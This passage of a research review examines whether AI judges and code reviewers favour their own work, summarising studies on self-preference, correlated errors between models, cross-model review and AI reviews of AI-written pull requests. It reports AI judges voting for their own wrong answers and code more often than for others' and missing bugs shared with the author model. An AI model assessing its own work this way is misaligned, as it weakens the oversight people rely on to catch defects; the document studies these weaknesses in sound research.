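| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7% | 29.7% | +9.0 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 41.0% | 32.6% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0% | 38.4% | +6.6 points |
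| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 28.6% | +1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 14.8% | +0.5 points (not significant) |

Seven of the 11 judges still had a significant excess after the control, of 1 to 10 points. For Qwen2.5-72B, the control removes 60% of the measured self-preference, but the judge still voted for its own wrong code about two-thirds more often than for anyone else's. That would matter a great deal to a team that relied on it to stop bugs, though the estimate is based on only 45 tasks. For five of the six judges in the table, the rate of voting for their own wrong code is lower than Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because Roytburg and colleagues average the probability of each vote instead of counting final verdicts.

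Some of the excess may still reflect quality, because one wrong answer can be worse than another. A strong judge fails only the harder tasks, and a weaker model that fails the same task may fail it more crudely, which would give the judge good reason to find its own mistake more convincing. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only the two models closest to the judge in overall ability. Averaged over maths, facts and code, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points. Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 11.6 to 3.9, which is too close to zero to rule out chance. Part of the excess that survived the control was therefore probably due to a difference in ability.

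In a second check, Roytburg and colleagues kept only the cases in which the other model had given the same wrong answer as the judge. Otherwise, a judge might prefer its own answer only because it would make the same mistake again. With the mistake held constant, Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 7.9 points, Qwen2.5-32B of 11.8 and Llama-3.3-70B of 13.5. These judges seem to have preferred their own way of presenting the mistake. The researchers say that both checks agree with their main results. That is fair for the overall pattern, but the numbers for individual judges vary a good deal. Llama-3.3-70B's excess was 4.4 points with all the other models and 2.1 with the two most similar ones.

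### Whether longer reasoning helps

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a judge backs its own mistakes less often if it reasons before giving a verdict. Five of their judges first wrote a short chain of reasoning, averaging about 100 to 520 tokens for code. To get the longest reasoning, they replaced each judge with a version of similar size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. These versions wrote between 1,200 and 1,500 tokens before each verdict. The table shows harmful self-preference on MBPP+.

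| Judge | Verdict only | Short reasoning | Long reasoning (retrained version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 21% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44% | 35% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 33% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54% | 42% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% | 30% | 5% |

The drop between the first two columns is easier to interpret because the model stays the same. The judge in the last column is a different model judging its own new answers, so better training and a different set of failed tasks may account for some of the improvement. A judge can also lower its score by calling more ties, without finding the right answer.

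These figures don't show whether reasoning makes a judge less partial or just more accurate. Roytburg and colleagues reran the short-reasoning test with their control and found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference. In maths, Qwen2.5-7B's excess rose from 9 to 19 points.

Their results for code are more encouraging than that overall conclusion. With reasoning, the excess fell from 9.0 to 4.1 points for Llama-3.3-70B, from 6.9 to 2.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 6.6 to 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, and only Llama-3.3-70B's remained significant. Two judges voted for their own wrong code more often with reasoning. Qwen2.5-14B's rate rose from 26% to 37% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 15% to 30%. But both also voted for other models' wrong code much more often, so they mainly became less accurate. The comparison is rough because the runs with reasoning covered more failed tasks.

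### Evidence from newer models

Two experiments with recent models reach opposite conclusions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports the measurement view and builds on both papers above. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 sentences as ingredients for a story from a ready-made pool of 200, and did so 30 times. All ten then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made them. Because every selection came from the same pool, none carried the writing style of the model that made it.

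Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that controlled for how strict each judge was and how well each model's selections scored in general. Judges still favoured their own selections by 0.18 points, but this gap fell to zero when the researchers left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores.

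Much of this result comes from leaving out those two judges, but an analysis of all ten that allowed the degree of self-preference to vary by judge also showed no significant effect on average. In that analysis, the judges differed by roughly half a point. Some may favour their own selections while others mark theirs down, as Yang and colleagues found with pairs of equally good answers. The design also can't detect a preference for familiar style, because it removes style altogether.

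Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in every model they tested. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, unlabelled and in random order. The main measure keeps the answer the same and changes the judge:

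answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

The bias is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. For example, it is +2 if they place the answer fifth and the model places it third. The bias averaged +1.22 places and ranged from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about the same (+1.26) when the judges received no scoring criteria.

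Differences in answer quality can't explain the favouritism, because all the judges ranked the same answers. Poor judging could explain part of it. A judge that ranks partly at random will place a bad answer nearer the middle than careful judges do, which may explain some of the bias of the two Qwen models, whose answers came last overall. But random ranking would push a top answer down, and Claude Opus 5 put its own top-ranked answers almost a full place higher than the other judges did. Random ranking would also hardly move answers already near the middle, as GPT-5.6 Sol's were on average.

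The remaining bias could come from medical opinion. A model that rates one treatment best will recommend it in its own answer and rank other answers accordingly. The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so nobody yet knows whether the authors or the outside judges were closer to the truth. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, used a similar comparison and found that GPT-5.1 favoured models from its own developer, even after the researchers removed GPT-5.1's own conversations.

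The closest parallel in code is *Style, Not Self* (2026), which compared each judge's choices with those of a neutral judge on the same solutions to MBPP tasks. Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, about 11 percentage points more often than the other two judges chose Claude's. No judge's self-preference was significant on normalised code, which suggests that surface style explains the preference.

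### How a correction can hide bias

A correction for quality can make a biased judge look fair. The simplest correction takes how often the judge picks its own answer and subtracts how often that answer should win. Suppose the judge's own answer is right on 30 of 40 tasks. On 20 of the tasks, the judge can tell which answer is right, and it picks its own on the 15 where its own is right. On the other 20, it is unsure and favours its own answer three to one, so it picks its own another 15 times. It has then picked its own answer 30 times, as often as that answer is right, so the subtraction gives zero even though the judge favours itself when unsure.

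The same subtraction can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose the judge's own answer is right on only 10 of the 40 tasks. On the 20 tasks it is sure about, it chooses correctly and picks its own answer 5 times. On the other 20 it chooses at random and picks its own answer 10 times on average. The total is 15, five more than the number of tasks its answer got right. Roytburg and colleagues' control handles both cases correctly, because it measures whether the judge treats its own wrong answers differently from other models' wrong answers.

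The choice of measure also matters for the medical answers. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30% of its competitors, but the other judges ranked it even lower. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them 2.2 places higher. Raw scores reflect both a judge's strictness and its preferences, so a strict judge can appear to undervalue its own work while still ranking it near the top. Ansari and colleagues use ranks as their main measure for this reason.

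Even a good control fails if it matches answers too loosely. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. This would overturn the best-known evidence for self-preference if the two sets of summaries were equally good, but the other models' summaries may have been better. They came from newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and "inferior" meant only that GPT-5 had preferred a third summary to both. A difference in quality could have hidden a real preference by GPT-4 for its own work.

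Some corrections rely on AI judges to define quality. *Beyond the Surface* takes its "gold" judgements from other models, and Chae and colleagues estimate the quality of a selection from the scores of the same ten judges they are testing. If all of these models favour the same style, the correction will count that preference as quality and subtract it from the measured favouritism. Tests on code, such as those Chen and colleagues ran, don't have this problem, though they measure only whether the code works.

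None of the code experiments in this section included human-written code. The evaluator quality baseline compares one model's wrong code with another model's wrong code, so a general preference for AI-written code cancels out. A reviewer that was lenient towards every model's bugs but strict about a person's would still have zero excess self-preference.

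## The view that shared mistakes matter more than favouritism

A reviewer with no preference for any author can still approve a bad change because it misses the fault, and on this view that is the bigger danger. Language models learn from much of the same text, and companies train them with similar methods, so the model that reviews the card-payment code may have the same gap in its knowledge as the model that wrote it. If neither model accounts for a lost reply from the bank, the double charge goes through, even though the reviewer would have treated a person's code the same way.

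Hiding the author's name or style doesn't help a reviewer catch defects that both the author model and the reviewer model tend to miss. Switching to another company's model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. So the view depends on how similar different models' mistakes are, and on how many more defects another company's model catches than the same model does on a second look.

### What a second reviewer adds

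Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of all defects. The share that both miss is

both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's misses don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same defects. The m² term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from shared mistakes.

A miss rate of 30% is realistic. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of review agents on real bugs from GitHub projects, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs within its top five findings. If two reviewers each miss 30% of defects independently, 9% of defects get past both. If their misses correlate at 0.6, 21.6% do (0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21). With that correlation, the second reviewer catches only about 8 of every 30 defects the first one misses, instead of 21.

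The same calculation applies to an author and a reviewer, since an accidental bug is one the author overlooked. If each overlooks 30% of possible defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the reviewer misses 72% of the defects the author left in. A model's catch rate on bugs in code it didn't write could therefore be a poor guide to how well it reviews its own.

Most measured correlations are lower than 0.6. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, and counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where AI judges checked product labels for online shops, the average was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from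 different families. If each reviewer missed 30% of defects, then at those correlations two reviewers from the same family would both miss 20.1% of defects, and two from different families would both miss 16.1%. Using different families would help, but the rate would still be well above the 9% expected if the reviewers' errors were independent. Neither study involved code, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

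Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem. Judges with an average error correlation of r are equivalent to about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, where n is the number of judges, so Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. People share mistakes too, but Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 votes. That comparison probably favours people, because the annotators' majority vote defined the right answer.

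### How alike models' mistakes are

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. Their measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

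CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that both models pick the same option in a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The calculation uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model split 51 to 49 counts as close to one split 49 to 51. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. With four options, it is

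chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ 3

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right answer. If both are 0.8, chance agreement is 0.653. If the models actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.147 ÷ 0.347, or 0.42. A value of 0 means that they are no more alike than their accuracy implies.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice, which was used to measure accuracy and similarity, and once in its own words. The judges accepted or rejected the free-form answers without an answer key. All nine accepted more answers from models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and the share accepted. Some of this was deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. After controlling for accuracy,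 the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer applicants like themselves. But a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answers, which a similar model will tend to share. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) show in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that shared mistakes can produce the effect without favouritism. They used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking other models. This judge model was never shown the other models' answers, so it couldn't favour any of them. The marking still overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, especially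 those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

Models often made the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options tempt almost everyone, so not all of the excess over guessing comes from shared training. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. But models with different company names may not be different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues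 knew of no public connection between them.

Both studies found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. If the trend continued, AI reviewers would share more of the AI author's mistakes just as people came to rely on them more. But the evidence comes from older models answering multiple-choice questions, and a more recent study of code found the opposite trend.

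### Shared bugs in code

Engineers worried about shared mistakes long before AI wrote code. One way to make software reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, then use whichever output most of the programs produce. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers each write a missile-defence program from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

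In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common bug was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

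Using different coding tools, often with models from different companies, only modestly reduced shared failures. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same tool, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) from different tools. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Some of the shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which would mislead an unrelated reviewer too.

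A larger study gives more reason to mix models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs written by twelve models for 224 contest problems and combined the programs by vote in groups of three. Groups from a single model achieved 27% of the reliability gain expected if the programs failed independently, and groups from a mix of models achieved 44%.

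In this study, stronger models' failures were less like other models' failures. One likely reason is that weaker models share simple errors that stronger ones avoid. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly, and the strongest models wrote none. The study also differed from Goel and Kim in measuring which tests a partly working program fails. It included none of the very largest models, so neither this trend nor the opposite one is a safe forecast for today's best. But even the stronger models repeated their own mistakes across attempts. If that carries over to review, code written by a strong model has the most to gain from an outside reviewer.

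It may not carry over completely, because spotting a bug is a different task from avoiding one. The previous section's finding that models judge badly on tasks they fail as authors suggests that it partly carries over.

### Judging one's own, a relative's and a stranger's mistakes

The most systematic comparison of reviewers from the same and different families used maths, logic and factual questions rather than code. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models check their own answers, those of other models in their family and those of unrelated models. They measured the benefit as

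verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers its reviewer accepts are correct, the gain from review is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from unrelated models. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own, whether or not the two models were related.

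These results have another possible explanation. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that the ability of the model that writes an answer affects how easy its errors are to detect. When a strong model checks its own answers, the errors may be subtler than when it checks those of unrelated models, many of which are weaker.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) addressed this problem, though for questions about medical images. Six models each judged the same set of wrong answers, drawn from all six, without being told which model wrote each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors were accepted, every model was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those odds, a judge that accepted 30% of comparable wrong answers by others would accept 50% to 79% of its own. A model that misread an image when answering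 may well misread it the same way when judging, but the experiment can't rule out that models prefer their own phrasing.

Roytburg and colleagues' check on matching wrong answers, described in the previous section, helps separate shared mistakes from favouritism. Some judges still preferred their own version when another model had made the same mistake, so shared mistakes don't fully explain the preference.

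### A fresh copy or an outside model

Programmers who recommend a second model often do so from experience. In paddo's log, 29 of the 51 reviews by other companies' models found a serious bug, though these bugs were in only about ten changes. In one case, the code counted a refund twice after a timeout at the payment company Stripe, much like the double charge in the shop example. Two outside models found this bug independently. However, about a quarter of the outside models' findings were wrong, and Claude had reviewed the code at only medium effort.

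The log has no second review by Claude, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much from reviewing the code again. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) gives the same warning about its similar one-off comparison of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In that paper, two runs of the same review design scored 15 and 20 out of 24, so repeating a review can by itself turn up many new bugs.

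*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the missing comparison between adding a second review by the same model and adding one by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%) between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). In the second pair, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. Both missed 65 of the same errors, more than the 54 or so expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was 0.31.

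This result may reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than a benefit from mixing models. GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as Claude's two reviews together. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 also did almost as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 errors against 82 among the 145 for which Song could compare them. The automatic program that matched findings to planted errors may have undercounted Claude's, because many were in English while the answer key was in Korean.

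On the code modules alone, GPT-5.4 caught slightly more of the errors than Claude (40.0% against 36.7%), but a smaller share of its findings matched a planted error (35.6% against 46.9%). GPT-5.4 had also seen the original request, which Claude had not. More importantly, Claude planted these errors on purpose, so the experiment can't show whether a reviewer misses the same mistakes that the author makes without noticing.

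In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on genuine mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each then reviewed both sets. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final version, corrected if necessary.

| Author | Reviewer | Wrong solutions repaired | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
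| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

The strongest reply to the view that a model can't usefully review itself is that a fresh copy of GPT-5.5 repaired 64% of the solutions GPT-5.5 had got wrong. Claude repaired five more, but it was also the better programmer. Working alone, it had failed only 10 of the 116 problems, so it had already solved at least 23 of the 33 that GPT-5.5 failed. Much of its advantage could therefore come from ability rather than from making different mistakes. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it repaired no more errors than Claude did and broke far more correct code. A reviewer that only comments on code would do less damage, since someone could ignore its bad suggestions.

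Using a different model also added little in other tests on code. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), four models searching once each would be expected to find 68 of 95 known security holes, while the best single model found 65 in four searches. AI had originally discovered all of these holes, so the test leaves out any that AI systems tend to overlook, which are the ones that matter most for this view. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models on 150 code samples. Adding another model's findings to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 made the overall result worse, because the extra false alarms outweighed the few extra bugs. In 19 samples, none of the five models found anything.

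So an outside reviewer has to be good as well as different. For two reviewers with different miss rates, the formula becomes

both miss = m₁m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the first reviewer misses 30% of defects. If a second copy also misses 30%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.6, the two together leave 21.6% undetected. Replacing the second copy with an outside model that misses 50%, with a correlation of 0.3, leaves 21.9%, so its lower correlation brings no benefit. If the outside model missed only 30%, with the same correlation of 0.3, 21.9% would fall to 15.3%. Song's cheapest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was roughly like the weaker outside model. It found 20% to 24% of the planted errors per review, compared with 27% for a fresh copy of Claude.

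## What happens when AI reviewers face both AI-written and human-written code

Almost nobody has directly tested whether AI reviewers judge AI-written code differently from human-written code. The code experiments in the last two sections compared models only with each other. No experiment from 2026 appears to have given AI reviewers human and AI solutions to the same tasks, with known defects, and compared the verdicts. The nearest evidence is a 2025 experiment on models that are now very old and a short comparison that OpenAI made with its own code. In both, the reviewer treated AI-written code more leniently or missed more of its bugs, but both results have other plausible explanations. Several larger studies of current tools count the comments that AI reviewers leave on GitHub, but nobody knows which of those comments were right.

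### Eight models judge functions by models and by people

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) used CoderEval, a set of programming problems from real projects. Each problem has a description, a function written by a person, and tests. The researchers dropped problems with unreliable tests, such as those that an empty function could pass, leaving 184 in Java and 190 in Python. Eight models then wrote solutions: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, and three sizes each of DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama. Each model judged all 2,686 functions one at a time, reasoning step by step before answering whether the function was correct. The prompt left out who had written the function.

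None of the models judged the code well. GPT-4-turbo, the best of them, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions but also 50% of the wrong ones. In Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones.

To look for favouritism, Crupi and colleagues calculated a bias coefficient for each judge and each author:

bias coefficient = share of functions the judge accepts − share that pass the tests

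The table shows the Java results for the five judges that the paper treats as reliable enough to interpret. A positive value means the judge overrates the author's code.

| Judge | Its own code | Other models' code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | +0.41 | +0.19 to +0.35 | −0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +0.13 | 0.00 to +0.14 | −0.72 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | +0.24 | +0.28 to +0.36 | −0.36 |
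| CodeLlama 34B | +0.37 | +0.41 to +0.53 | −0.27 |
| CodeLlama 13B | +0.26 | +0.29 to +0.43 | −0.42 |

Only GPT-4-turbo overrated its own code significantly more than other models' code, and the effect was negligible. Three of the judges overrated their own code least. Every judge overrated AI code on average and underrated human code. The human coefficient averages −0.45 for these five judges and −0.37 for all eight (the paper's table swaps the two labels). Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code may look less natural to a model than code written by itself or another model. That would fit Żatuchin's finding that models share a preference for AI-written product descriptions.

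Much of the gap comes from the way they measured it, though. Every human function in the study passes its tests, because the researchers had removed the ones that didn't. A judge can't overrate code that is all correct, so the human coefficient can't rise above zero. Many of the AI functions were wrong, and each wrong function that a judge accepts pushes the coefficient up. Written out in full, it is

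bias coefficient = (share wrong × false acceptance rate) − (share correct × false rejection rate)

Suppose a judge treats every author alike and has GPT-4-turbo's overall error rates in Java, so it accepts 50% of incorrect code and rejects 28% of correct code. It would score −0.28 on human code, all of which is correct, and about +0.24 on AI code, a third of which is correct. A gap of roughly 0.5 would therefore appear without any bias, compared with GPT-4-turbo's actual gap of about 0.75.

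A fairer comparison uses only correct functions. GPT-4-turbo accepted 53% of those written by humans. The paper doesn't report the rate for AI code, but its other numbers imply that about 390 of the 1,221 AI-written Java functions were correct and that GPT-4-turbo accepted roughly 80% of those. The judge was therefore much more likely to reject correct human code than correct AI code, even after allowing for the flaw in the coefficient.

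The judges may still not be responding to authorship. The human functions cover all 184 problems, including those no model solved, while correct AI functions exist only for problems that at least one model solved. Judges are less reliable on problems they can't solve. Human functions from real projects may also call helper code that the judge can't see. Crupi and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 80 Java and 58 Python problems that need no outside code and found the models no better at judging, but they don't say whether the gap between human and AI code shrank. Comparing verdicts only on problems that both a person and a model had solved would control for difficulty.

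AI reviewers also reject a lot of correct code for reasons unrelated to its author. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge that correct code fails its requirements, and that more detailed prompts can make them report errors that don't exist. Crupi and colleagues read a sample of false rejections and found that the most common cause (33%) was that the model had made something up, for instance by criticising a statement that wasn't in the function.

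The researchers also tested how far verdicts depend on the form of the code. They rewrote 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted, without changing what the functions did, for example by turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals are probably chance, since GPT-4-turbo might also have rejected some of the original functions if it had judged them a second time. Even so, a judge this unstable could easily favour one group of authors because of how they structure their code.

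The same paper has a separate experiment on code summaries, which are short descriptions of what a function does. Five of the models and the original developers summarized 198 functions. The five models and nine people with experience of the subject then scored the summaries from 1 to 5, with three people scoring each one. Here the bias coefficient is the model's score minus the median human score. For Java, GPT-4-turbo overrated the completeness of the developers' summaries by 0.29 points and of its own by 0.13. For readability, the figures were 0.76 and 0.18. It showed no significant preference for its own summaries on any measure.

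So the apparent bias against human authors vanishes, or even reverses, when the same model judges prose. But the top of the rating scale limits this coefficient. Human raters gave GPT-4-turbo's summaries an average of 4.68 out of 5 for completeness, so the judge could overrate them by at most 0.32. They gave the developers' summaries 2.97, which left far more room for overrating. GPT-4-turbo did rank the developers' summaries last for completeness, below CodeLlama 7B's, whereas human raters narrowly put CodeLlama 7B's last.

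All eight models date from 2023 or early 2024, and a reviewer that accepts half of all wrong code is very different from those companies use now. The experiment is a baseline to repeat with current models, but it is weak evidence of whether Claude or GPT-6 would reject correct code more often when a person wrote it than when a model did.

### OpenAI's reviewer on Codex's code and on people's

OpenAI has used a much stronger reviewer to compare AI-written and human-written code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this reviewer, which is built into OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and checks every pull request inside the company. The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks.

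OpenAI reports that the reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI takes the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer works about equally well on both kinds of code, and that using one model to write and review code therefore hasn't seriously weakened oversight.

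The rates support little of that conclusion. OpenAI doesn't say what share of human-written pull requests receives a comment, so we can't tell whether the reviewer comments less often on Codex's. The share of comments that lead to a change measures how useful the comments are, not how many bugs the reviewer misses. For example, a reviewer that flagged one obvious bug in Codex's code and missed nine others would score 100% if the flagged bug were then fixed.

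A second test in the same post measured missed bugs more directly. The researchers took problems that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, then checked how many GPT-5.1-Codex found with different amounts of thinking time. It consistently found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. With less thinking time, the share it found also fell more for AI-written code.

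This is the most relevant published result on the question, and it is in tension with OpenAI's reassurance. The model may have trouble detecting its own mistakes, or Codex's bugs may simply be harder to find, as OpenAI suggests. The post reports no test with an unrelated reviewer that could distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI's test also excludes any bug the earlier reviewer missed. If successive OpenAI models miss the same kinds of bugs, and those bugs are more common in Codex's code than in human-written code, the true gap is wider than the measured one.

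### What AI reviewers do on GitHub

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, assembled the largest collection of AI reviews of AI-written code. They searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for traces of coding agents, such as a standard line in a pull request's description or an account controlled by the vendor. They discarded 38% of the candidates, nearly all because the only evidence was a branch name, which any user can choose. That left 2.83 million agent-written pull requests.

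Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. A reviewer from the same product as the author reviewed 208,145 of them, and one from a different product reviewed 45,269, with 4,773 getting both. The researchers found 97 cases in the first quarter of 2025 and more than 80,000 in the third.

Whether a product reviews its own code depends mostly on how its maker has set it up. Among AI-reviewed pull requests, the share reviewed by the same product that wrote them was 95.7% for Copilot, 54.1% for OpenAI's Codex, and 0.5% for Claude Code. Anthropic's review service had been open to customers for only about a month when the data ended.

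Four products reviewed enough code of both kinds for a comparison. The table shows the average number of comments per pull request. The last column is the size of Cliff's delta, the chance that a randomly chosen pull request from the reviewer's own product has more comments than one from another product, minus the chance that it has fewer. The size ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap between the two groups).

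| Reviewer | Other products' code | Own product's code | Difference | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 | +58% | 0.15 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 | +65% | 0.14 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 | +64% | 0.27 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 | −2% | 0.02 |

On average, three of the four reviewers left far more comments on their own product's code, but the effect sizes are small or negligible. Both can be true because a few pull requests with very many comments raise the average. Suppose a reviewer leaves one comment on each of 100 pull requests from other products. On 100 from its own product, it leaves one comment on each of 97 and 21 on each of the other three. The average rises from 1 to 1.6, although 97 of the 100 pull requests from its own product received the same number of comments as those from other products.

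The extra comments may have causes other than strictness, so they aren't clear evidence against self-preference. A reviewer has more to comment on when a change is bigger or worse. A product may also review its own pull requests again after every revision, and so leave more comments without being harder to satisfy. Comment counts also don't reflect how serious each comment is. Ten remarks about variable names add more to the count than one warning that the code will charge a customer twice, though only the warning would stop a bad change.

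CodeRabbit, a tool that only reviews code, labels its own comments, so Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could see some of what those comments were about. It suggested restructuring the code in 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests and 10.5% of those on Copilot's. Since the reviewer is the same, the difference must come from something about the pull requests, but that could be their size, language or project as easily as which AI wrote them. The researchers draw no conclusion about the quality of the code.

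Review speed is just as hard to interpret. The median wait for a first review was 4.7 minutes when a product reviewed its own code and 1.2 minutes otherwise. The longer wait is only weak evidence that products don't approve their own code too readily, because Copilot is a slow reviewer and wrote most of the same-product reviews. The researchers also had usable times for only 32% of the same-product pairs, against 79% of the others.

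The study also identifies products rather than models, but self-preference is a claim about models. If one company's agent writes a change with Claude and another company's tool reviews it with Claude, the study counts that as a review by a different product, even though the model is checking its own work. A company could also use one model to write code and another to review it under the same brand. Either mismatch would make it harder to detect any real difference between how models review their own code and how they review other code.

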